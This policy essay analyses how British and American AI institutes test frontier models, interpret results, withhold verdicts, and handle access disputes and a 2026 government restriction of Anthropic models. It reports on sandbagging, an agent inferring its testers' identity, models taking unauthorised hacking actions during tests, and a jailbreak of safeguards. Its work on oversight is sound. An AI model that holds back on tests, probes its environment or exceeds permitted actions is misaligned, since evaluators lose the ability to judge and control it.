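Testers can make a failure more informative by helping the model. In one of UK AISI's tasks, the attacker must corrupt a network's address records to send victims to the wrong machine. Sonnet failed all ten attempts. US AISI and UK AISI reported that, when a human tester then worked with it, Sonnet found every device on the network and, once it understood the task, devised a correct plan, but still couldn't carry it out. This is much better evidence of inability than ten more failures, because a model that fails even with skilled help probably can't do the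 task alone. But such help takes an expert's time, and the result covers only one task.

Testers can therefore show that a model is over a threshold more easily than they can show that it is safe. The first requires only that the model succeed often enough at the tasks the threshold describes, while the second requires ruling out success with better tools, at other tasks and in other kinds of harm, or showing that the safeguards would stop it. Mythos Preview captured The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, which was enough for UK AISI to state what the model could at least do to a weakly defended business, whereas three failures in three attempts would have supported almost no conclusion.

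### Models that may recognise a test

Researchers worry that a model might fail a test on purpose to look harmless, which they call sandbagging. UK AISI wrote in *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, that recent leading models had shown early signs of the abilities this requires, and it planned to test for several forms of the behaviour. A model might detect a test and hold back, behave well until a date by which pre-release testing should be over, or do something harmful so rarely that testers miss it. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of finding nothing.

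Some agents can learn a lot about where they are running. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a closed-off environment on its own research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one human operator, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that knows it is running there has a strong clue that it is being tested. It may still perform as usual, however, and the report gives no evidence that OpenClaw held back.

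Sandbagging undermines a finding that a model is safe, and more runs can't fix this. The 26% limit assumes that the model tries every time. If it holds back because it has recognised the institute's name, it will probably do so in the next 300 attempts too. The tiered system makes this worse, since a model that holds back in the quick tests gives the testers no reason to start the slow ones. Sandbagging mostly doesn't affect a finding of danger, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it is able to.

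Tests of how a model chooses to behave are more vulnerable, because a model that recognizes a test can look more or less dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra, for example, may have attacked outside targets because it noticed that they were simulated. Another model might behave well only because it noticed the test.

UK AISI is looking for ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides its abilities during a test. In 2025 it was investigating whether it could monitor a model's written reasoning for signs that the model had noticed a test, and whether simple detectors trained on the model's internal activity could reveal deception. That December it published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. The evidence that models could hide abilities is stronger than the evidence that they routinely do, so reassuring results deserve less confidence but shouldn't be ignored.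 A report that a model failed at dangerous tasks should state the assumption that the model was trying and describe how the testers checked it.

### What became of the plan for thresholds

UK AISI expected the science to mature. In its 2024 post, it said it had begun to identify abilities that could lead to severe harm and should trigger protective action. Its longer-term ambition was to build a set of tests for each ability and "clearly define in advance which evaluation results we would consider above the threshold." It also wanted governments and companies to agree on what protections each threshold should require.

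Two years later Britain still has no agreed thresholds, as the House of Commons committee complained. Some of the groundwork continued in 2025, when the institute was working out which hacking abilities a model would need to cause serious harm and developing ways to relate test results to real-world risk. By that December it was assessing models against thresholds, but they were the developers' own, and the results stayed private.

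The government AI institutes have not agreed internationally on how to interpret test results. Britain coordinates their network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The network's first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers how to choose, run and debug automated tests. The network left the interpretation of results outside the document's scope, along with tests of agents and safeguards and studies of human uplift. The institutes have thus agreed on how to carry out the lightest kind of testing, which UK AISI said in 2024 could not support strong claims on its own.

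In October 2026 UK AISI turned to how developers should build and control their models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it said it hoped to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, and that it was not trying to impose requirements. It may use its own thresholds in private, but despite the plan to define in advance which results count as too dangerous, its published work contains no such definitions.

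Meanwhile, twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies in the paper's original 2024 survey all used capability thresholds, such as the potential to help someone develop a biological weapon. The companies work with the same immature science, so it evidently permits some kind of threshold. These thresholds can be vague, as OpenAI's definition of Critical is, but a vague threshold may be good enough for deciding when to add protections. If a developer adds protections too early, it loses time and some users lose convenience, whereas wrongly declaring a model safe could lead people to drop precautions they need.

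### Silence or a stated degree of confidence

*Early lessons* argues convincingly against assurances that a model is safe. Its argument is a weaker reason for never declaring that a model is over a danger threshold, and it does not rule out a judgement with a stated degree of confidence.

Governments often make such judgements before the science is settled. Britain's cyber agency predicted that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years. Ilott and Leung quoted that prediction in the same post where they wrote that UK AISI never endorses the safety of a particular model. Predicting the effects of a whole technology is less awkward than judging one company's product, but it is hardly easier scientifically.

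The institutes' own advice also allows such judgements. UK AISI reported that by early 2026 the network's members had agreed that evaluators who use their results to support claims about real-world effects should explain their reasoning and state the uncertainties. France's institute recommends settling at the start which decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

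UK AISI already has a procedure that could accommodate this. To save time, AISI drafts and approves its reports before it starts work on a new model, including the headline statements that it expects to make. It could add what it would conclude from each possible result. For the invented Model M, which captured a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, the conclusion might then read:

> We are highly confident that Model M can capture an undefended network like this one without help. We think it could likely do the same to a small company's real network. We cannot judge whether it could capture networks with active defenders, because we did not test any.

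A judgement that a model is safe would need a longer argument, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Three weeks after UK AISI called the science too nascent for certification, it published a post on how to write the part of a safety case that shows a system has no offensive cyber capabilities. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) lays out the steps. The writer describes how harm could occur, derives stand-in tasks from those descriptions, specifies how to run the tests, and connects the results to a claim about safety. The template is a proof of concept and fills none of the gaps by itself. But it puts each assumption in writing, so a critic who doubts the elicitation, for instance, can see which conclusions depend on it.

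If AI testers stated a degree of confidence, they would seldom find out whether they were right, especially if a developer strengthened its safeguards in response to their warning. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can check how often it rained after forecasts of a 70% chance. The testers' first estimates would also be partly guesswork. Readers may drop the qualifications, as the institutes themselves did when they left the warning about release out of their web summary on Sonnet.

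UK AISI has given an opinion despite these difficulties at least once. In the Trends Report, it judged that models would probably fail to copy themselves to other computers in the real world. It based this on stand-in tasks and its own view of how the later steps would go. This evidence was no more mature than its evidence on hacking.

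## The case that a tester without legal power should not certify

Better tests alone would not lead UK AISI to certify models, because it does not consider certification its job. When the AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, set out its approach to evaluations in February 2024, it kept to the position in its founding paper that it was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and was not responsible for release decisions. It also told developers that its feedback came "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy".

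This disclaimer leaves the developer responsible for the harm if the tests miss a danger, and for the delay if they raise a false alarm. The institute called itself a "secondary check", which makes the developer's own testing the primary one. techUK (2024), the trade body for British technology companies, understood the statement the same way and wrote that the evaluations were not meant as "stamps" for safe or unsafe systems.

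The American institute belongs to an agency with a similar tradition. When NIST names a commercial product in a publication, it normally adds a notice that this implies no recommendation or endorsement. Federal rules on NIST calibration and testing go further by barring customers from using a result to suggest that the agency endorses the manufacturer or guarantees how an item will perform later. A thermometer maker can mention that NIST calibrated its reference instrument, but not that NIST approves of its thermometers. Under the rules, each result also applies only to the item NIST tested, at the time of the test. That limit would be sensible for AI models too, since a developer can update a model and keep its name, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

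### What a government pass would do

A developer would put a government pass in its advertising, and some customers would assume it covered more than it did. The testers might have looked only at hacking and biology, while a hospital wants to know whether the model gives bad medical advice.

Customers might also stop checking models themselves once a government has passed them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government's test misses one dangerous model in five and customers' own checks miss one in two. If the errors are independent, one dangerous model in ten gets past both. If customers trust the pass and drop their own checks, one in five gets through. The pass has then doubled the number of dangerous models in use, even though the government's test is much better than the customers' checks. This argument is weaker for people who never checked anything, probably including most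 chatbot users, because they would lose nothing by trusting the pass.

If testing were voluntary, a missing pass would also be hard to interpret. The AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it could not evaluate every released model. It chose models by their estimated risk, using clues such as the amount of computing used to train them. A model without a pass might have failed the tests, its developer might have refused access, or the institute might have thought the model too weak to be worth testing. A regulator could avoid much of this confusion by making the tests compulsory.

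After an accident, a pass from UK AISI could help a developer argue that it had taken reasonable care, and ministers would have to explain why their institute had approved the model. Official approval can give manufacturers stronger protection under American law on medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a patient injured by a burst catheter could not sue under state law over the safety of its design, because federal regulators had approved the device before it went on sale. That protection comes from a statute, and an informal pass from UK AISI would have no such legal force.

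Finally, certifying a model as safe means deciding how much risk is acceptable, and no law gives either institute the authority to make that decision. Even setting a filter involves such a decision. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the filters on its Fable 5 model to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Testers can measure how often a filter makes each kind of mistake, but someone still has to decide how many programmers with harmless requests it is acceptable to block in order to stop one attacker.

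These are good reasons not to call a model safe, but weaker reasons not to call one dangerous. A warning doesn't encourage customers to be less careful, and a developer can hardly use it as a defence after an accident.

An official body can reach a conclusion without having the power to regulate. The US National Transportation Safety Board can't ground an airliner or fine an airline, but it publishes what it considers the probable cause of the crashes it investigates and recommends changes. Congress dealt with blame separately, by keeping the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. It also gave the board legal authority to investigate, which UK AISI lacks.

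### Developers already cite government tests

Developers can use government tests as reassurance even when the tester withholds a certificate. Anthropic did so twice in June 2026, after the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its teams had worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers before launch, spending "thousands of hours in total" attacking Fable's safeguards. It said the tests showed the safeguards to be substantially more effective than those of any previously released model. It did not say how many of those hours the governments contributed or what either government concluded.

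Anthropic went further when it announced Fable's return on 30 June. It wrote that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This opinion concerns only the safeguards, but many readers of a launch announcement would take it as a government endorsement of the model. Anthropic gave no score and did not describe CAISI's tests, so readers can't tell how hard the researchers had tried to get past the safeguards.

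The false-assurance argument counts against silence as well as certificates, because a developer can supply its own conclusion if the tester publishes none. Readers can discount a company's account of its own product more easily than an official certificate, however. The institutes could also limit the problem without certifying anything, through access agreements that require a developer that mentions the tests to publish the institute's summary alongside the claim, including what the institute didn't test.

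### Laws that give someone the job

The argument that certification is not a tester's role applies to testers without legal power, but some governments now have that power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

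The Commission can attach consequences to what it finds, which UK AISI says is not its own job. But a finding that a developer broke the law does not show that its model is dangerous, since a company could fail to hand over required documents about a harmless model. By December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how much it will publish about the models it examines.

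An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require large developers of advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An independent auditor can reach a conclusion without putting the state's name on it, which eases the worry about shifting blame to the government. An audit can still give false assurance, though, because a company can advertise a clean audit as easily as a government pass.

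### The American government intervenes

The US federal government began to influence AI model releases directly in 2026. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Britain has never published a capability threshold of this kind, although the American one covers only hacking.

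Under the order, developers could ask the government whether a model met the threshold. They could then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Both steps were voluntary, and the order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. Just Security, an online publication on law and policy, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

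Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, a power it already had. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was open only to selected partners. On 12 June the government sent a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either one. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

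Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration said it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally.

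Anthropic then tested other models on the same material and reported that all of them, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't already get elsewhere and was a poor reason to withdraw Fable. But this account comes from the company whose product the government had just restricted, and officials may have known something Anthropic didn't.

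Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a critical article from an AI news site, called the decision arbitrary and said it rested on no formal testing process or agreed thresholds. The dates lend this some support, because when the Commerce Department acted, the agencies still had 50 days to create the process Trump had ordered.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). An approval is a judgement on release,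 the strongest of the five kinds of statement, and this one came from the head of the department that contains CAISI.

According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own testers at CAISI thought that even Fable's original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, their view is hard to reconcile with the department's decision to restrict the model because someone got past those safeguards. Both positions could be reasonable, since strong safeguards can still have one serious gap. CAISI may also have formed its opinion only after the ban. A published report could have shown what the testers found and when.

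Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the proposal, a jailbreak would get a higher score if it

- gave attackers much more ability than existing tools do,
- worked for many kinds of attack,
- took little effort to turn into a real attack, and
- was easy for others to find or obtain.

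Amazon's technique would score low on the first of these if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. Companies benefit from lenient criteria, so a government might not adopt theirs unchanged. Still, the proposal shows that criteria can be published without describing how to carry out any particular jailbreak.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Soon afterwards, on 26 June, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch. Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, recounts both events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that together the steps let the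 president determine what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

OpenAI agreed to the government's request, so it didn't necessarily need a licence, but this is a weak defence of the system given Anthropic's experience. According to Politico reporting that Bove cites, officials had asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. A developer that knows this has good reason to treat the next request as an order.

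Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects to the lack of public rules, disclosure and court review. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

In October another analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), also described the arrangement as de facto licensing. The open questions include which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to UK AISI, which had temporarily lost access to new models in September.

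### Seven pages that the public can't read

The American government has shown it can get a model withdrawn, and has told companies when they may release one. If a lack of power were the only reason public reports omit verdicts, these decisions should have come with published criteria and findings. Instead, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three people familiar with the discussions, that the White House would share the details of its framework only with the companies taking part.

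Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the nonprofit also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. The government produced 132 pages of records within two weeks, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says they revealed the framework only "very partly".

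On 30 October the White House's cyber office refused to release another 30 records, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of them, which includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. On legal authority, the government pointed to a seven-page draft executive order from May. In the other 28 records, mostly emails, AI companies were told which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

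The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government withheld the records despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September. Its grounds for withholding them included grave damage to national security, confidential business information and privileged legal advice.

The case for secrecy is clearest for the emails, because the names in them came from companies' confidential customer lists. The case is harder to judge for the framework. Publishing its seven pages might help a developer prepare for the tests, or an attacker learn what the government can detect, if they describe how the government tests a model's hacking ability. But publication would carry little risk if they mostly set out who must submit a model, by when, and what happens next.

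## The case for keeping findings confidential

According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), UK AISI cites security and intellectual property when it withholds test results, much the same reasons the White House gave for withholding its framework. Testers keep commercial information from a developer's rivals, test methods from the developer itself, and dangerous findings from attackers.

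### What testers keep secret, and from whom

An institute that tests a model before release knows how good it is and roughly when it will come out. The institute may also see information the company never publishes. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers its models at several stages of development, along with internal security information and data about its filters (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). UK AISI also wants developers to share the results of their own tests. Companies would not share all this if their competitors could read it a month later.

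Developers could misuse the institute's test methods. Suppose a model answers 30 of an institute's 100 harmful questions. A developer that had the list could train the model to refuse those 100, and the next test would give a score of zero, even if the model still answered 30% of the other harmful questions that people might ask. UK AISI therefore wants guarantees that developers won't log its tests. It wrote in 2024 that it needed to share enough for developers to trust and act on its results "without revealing our full testing methodology". When it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 32 of its 47 hacking challenges were ones that nobody had published. (It doesn't hide everything. Ilott and Leung announced in November 2024 that the institute was releasing dozens of its tests for others to use.)

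Some findings would directly help an attacker, such as a working jailbreak, a list of the steps towards a weapon that a model explains correctly, or the set of tools with which the model performed best. UK AISI warned that testers may even end up with a more dangerous AI system than they started with. In 2024 it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that involve national security, so it may sometimes keep part of a finding from the company whose model it tested.

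Some of these secrets need to be kept longer than others. A release date is sensitive only until the release. An institute can publish a test question once it has stopped using it, and a jailbreak once the developer has blocked it, but instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous.

UK AISI described its precautions in the same 2024 post. It divides its staff into groups with named members, who see only what they need for their work. It gives a separate code name to each main AI company and each pre-release test, so a misdirected email won't necessarily reveal which company has a model coming. It also has people regularly try to break into its systems to find weaknesses.

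The secrecy can extend to whether a test took place. Three people told TIME that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release, which nobody had previously reported. Two of them said the test had found no significant new risks, a result that seems unlikely to help an attacker.

### What is known about the access agreements

Britain's testing arrangement began as a political promise in May 2023, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and each agreed to let his government test new models before release. The two sides agreed on the phrase "early or priority access" but did not define it. The government then asked for the models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and a company's most valuable property. The companies refused, and the government dropped the request.

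The companies and the testers compromised on snooping. The models ran on the companies' computers, so employees could have watched the tests. The companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. To find out whether a model could help with a dangerous virus, testers ask it about a harmless one that requires the same skills.

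The American agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024. The table shows the terms in each country as TIME reported them in January 2025. They may have changed since.

| Term | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Date | May 2023 | August 2024 |
| Model weights | Companies refused | Not reported |
| Logs of the tests | Companies agreed to keep none | Not reported |
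| Who decides what to publish | Not reported | Not reported |
| Whether developers review drafts | Not reported | Not reported |

The last two rows matter most for explaining the missing verdicts, but the answers are unknown. A developer might have the right to correct errors in a draft, cut trade secrets, or block a report altogether, or it might have no rights at all. We also don't know how much of the agreements' text is public. Without this information, any claim that developers censor the reports, or that they can't, is a guess.

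The institutes' disclosures about their practice don't establish whether developers have a say over the public reports. US AISI and UK AISI gave Anthropic their findings on Sonnet early, but a company can receive findings without influencing what is published. UK AISI says its research directors and outside advisers give feedback on the draft reports it prepares before a test, which leaves open whether a developer sees the final version.

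### The biology findings that Britain withheld

US AISI published its biology results in the Sonnet report of November 2024. The joint summary says that UK AISI "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time" and gives no reason.

The British findings may have been more hazardous. US AISI had avoided the subject of biological weapons, whereas UK AISI studies biological misuse and employs national security officials as well as AI researchers. But the findings might also have been unfinished, or Anthropic might have objected to them, and the summary contains no evidence that favours one explanation over another.

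If the concern was that publication could help an attacker, it would justify withholding the questions and the model's answers. It is a weaker reason to withhold a one-sentence conclusion, such as that Sonnet was about as useful to a would-be attacker as the older models. The American institute published a similar sentence about its own multiple-choice questions without revealing any biology.

UK AISI's other publications suggest that it may consider biology results sensitive when they are tied to a named model. In May 2024 it published biology scores for five models identified only by colour, and in December 2025 it published its results on novices and virus recovery without naming any model. Its reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 name the models, but they are about hacking. This is an inference from a few reports, since the institute hasn't announced such a rule.

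### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

A developer with no right to change a report can still refuse the next test. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME in 2025, adding that this was hard to avoid while testing was voluntary. Two months earlier, Ilott and Leung had written that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, but the institute still has no power to demand a model.

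On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1, again the version with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations. Anthropic did not give UK AISI Mythos 5.1 to test before the release. Relaying a Financial Times report, Jones (2026) writes in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. UK AISI could still test Fable 5.1 after the launch, but it had no access to the less restricted version and missed the chance to find problems early.

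Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad "as quickly as possible". The Cabinet Office said that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Neither statement explains the decision. Ticong pointed out that the previous model, Mythos 5, had also been limited to selected American organisations, yet UK AISI had been allowed to test it.

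Some readers suspected a connection between Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI and the agency's earlier tests. In July, UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. Anthropic responded by pausing some outside hacking tests and tightening its controls. A company might reasonably hesitate to give a stronger model to a tester whose systems had failed to contain the last one, or it might resent the bad publicity. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not linked its decision to the July findings.

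A more likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked that UK AISI get new models only after American agencies had reviewed them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before other countries received the models. An American official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched two more GPT-6 models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

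If the policy was already in force on 1 September, it would also explain the case of Mythos 5.1. But UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the same week. Either the policy had exceptions or American agencies had already finished with Astra.

The Trump administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Companies may now share their models but don't have to. In November Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedicine to apply for the model through its recently expanded access programmes.

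The dispute shows how easily UK AISI can lose access. It is much weaker evidence that the institute would lose access for publishing a critical report, because the most likely cause was a request from Washington, not an offended developer.

The AI Security Institute continued to publish about the incident afterwards. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published on 23 October, examined why Mythos 5 had attempted the most serious attack. Admittedly, this was less risky than publishing a bad rating for an unreleased model would be. Anthropic had already acknowledged the incident, and the institute had its own failures to explain.

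### Whether a rating gives away secrets

A rating reveals far less than the scores behind it. A rating on a four-grade scale has four possible values, while a table of how often a model succeeded in ten attempts at each of 47 hacking challenges has 11⁴⁷. UK AISI mostly publishes scores and withholds ratings, which is the opposite of what one would expect if secrecy were its main reason for leaving things out. It has told the public how many steps of a simulated attack Mythos Preview completed and how many hours its testers needed to break GPT-5.5's safeguards, but not how dangerous it considers either model.

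Developers have the most commercial secrets to lose, yet they publish ratings themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the model as able to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company placed the model below its next threshold, at which a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but was somewhat uncertain about this. These ratings don't tell a reader how to make a weapon. Once a company has published such a rating, an institute could say whether it agrees without revealing trade secrets. METR, an independent evaluator, published a conclusion about Anthropic in November even though the company had redacted much of the evidence.

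A defender of secrecy can reply that even a short statement may be dangerous. If a government announced that a public model was unusually good at helping novices with biological weapons, it would be telling those novices which model to use. This objection is stronger for biology than for hacking, because a hacker can try several models in an afternoon and see which one breaks into a test machine. A novice can't easily check whether advice about a virus is correct, so an expert's opinion would help them more. Anthropic's own rating has already revealed some of this information, though a government's agreement would make it more credible. The objection is also much weaker when attackers can't access the model.

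A rating could also move markets. Jones reported that finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about an earlier Mythos model, even though no government had rated it. A bad rating might cut a company's value by billions, and anyone who saw the draft could profit by trading before publication. But governments already publish figures that move markets, such as inflation and unemployment. They limit the problem by announcing the publication time in advance and restricting who sees the numbers early. UK AISI's code names and need-to-know groups would also help.

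Secrecy also makes a rating harder to trust. If UK AISI rated a model "severe" and withheld the evidence because it was hazardous, the developer couldn't properly contest the rating in public and outsiders couldn't check it. That is a reason to publish as much of the evidence as is safe and to explain what was withheld. The problem is smaller when a model's scores are already public, because readers can compare the rating with them.

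The best argument for keeping ratings secret is that readers can draw conclusions from the ones that are withheld. Suppose an institute tests ten models, publishes reassuring ratings for eight, and withholds the other two because publishing them would be hazardous. Readers would guess that those two models were dangerous. To keep a dangerous rating secret, the institute would have to withhold some reassuring ones as well, and the simplest way to do that is to publish none.

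The institute could avoid that problem by rating every model it tests, on a fixed date after release. But if testing is voluntary, the developers who expect a bad rating would have the most reason to refuse it.

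## The critics' case that such reports weaken accountability

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, published *Safety first?* in May 2024, a few days before UK AISI released its first test results. The essay argued that UK AISI's approach was "failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe".

The essay gave several reasons besides the missing verdicts. Developers can train a model on the test questions or choose the tests that suit them. They can also change a product after the testers have seen it, and even a small change may undo its safeguards. Most fundamentally, the essay argued, safety depends on what people build with a model and how they use it. A regulator that approves a cancer drug knows roughly who will take it and why, but testers can learn little from testing GPT-4 about an app that somebody later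 builds on it.

The essay called for UK AISI to work with the regulators of particular industries and test AI products where people use them. It also called for Parliament to create powers to demand models, training data and documents, and to block releases that looked too dangerous. It noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, so the industry might have to help pay.

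Later research by the Ada Lovelace Institute supported the same view. For *Under the radar?* (2024), researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed developers, testing companies, academics and campaigners. They found that tests are useful but can't determine on their own whether a product is safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. In August 2025 the institute proposed five questions that a British AI bill should answer. They include who decides what "safe AI" means and how the government could know that a system is safe to deploy, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

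The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the government to build a body that could justifiably say more about whether models are safe, not for UK AISI to add a verdict to its existing reports. If laboratory tests can't establish safety, a pass based on them would mean little. UK AISI largely agreed about the tests, and it responded by limiting its claims. In May 2024 it wrote that people might use models in ways it had not anticipated and come to harm that its tests couldn't capture, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported.

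The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, had a simpler complaint about the November 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The group was alarmed that a model so skilled with DNA and protein sequences had such weak safeguards. It wrote that in any other industry, a product that failed key safety tests would be recalled and the company would delay the next version, neither of which happened with Sonnet.

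But Sonnet had not failed, because the institutes had set no pass mark. They also reported that other AI systems had similarly weak safeguards, so recalling Sonnet alone might have protected few people. The group saw the results as an alarming failure, though another reader could take them as evidence of an ordinary new model, and the institutes never said which reading was right.

### Five complaints that fit together

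A developer is accountable for releasing a model if somebody can make it justify the release, and if a poor justification costs it something. No single critic sets out the whole argument that reports without verdicts undermine this, but their complaints combine into one:

1. Readers can't tell whether a result is acceptable.
2. No result, however bad, obliges anyone to act.
3. That leaves the developer as the only one to grade its model.
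4. If the report doesn't name the model, nobody has to answer for the result.
5. An institute that never reaches a conclusion can never turn out to be wrong.

### Scores without a way to read them

Defenders of the reports can reply that raw scores let others judge a model by their own standards. A bank and a school may tolerate different risks, and a verdict would impose the institute's standard on both.

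A test score helps readers who know what it means. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting AI tests, argues that differing formats and missing context make it hard to see whether results apply to a reader's own use of a model. The readers with the most at stake may be the least able to work this out. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A hospital that has taken on this liability learns almost nothing useful from being told that a model solved 13 of 40 hacking challenges.

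Readers also need to know how much access the testers had. Suppose two teams each try for ten hours to break a model's filters and fail. One team has an ordinary customer account, while the other has a full description of how the filters work. The second team's failure is much better evidence that the filters are strong, but the two failures would look identical in a table of results.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside testing of advanced AI as of December 2025. Most testers could only send a model prompts and read its replies. They usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers' safety reports often left out the methods and sometimes the testers' names. *Audit Cards* (2025) took a quick look through published evaluations and adds that these evaluations tended not to specify the testers' resources or any commitment to act on the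 results.

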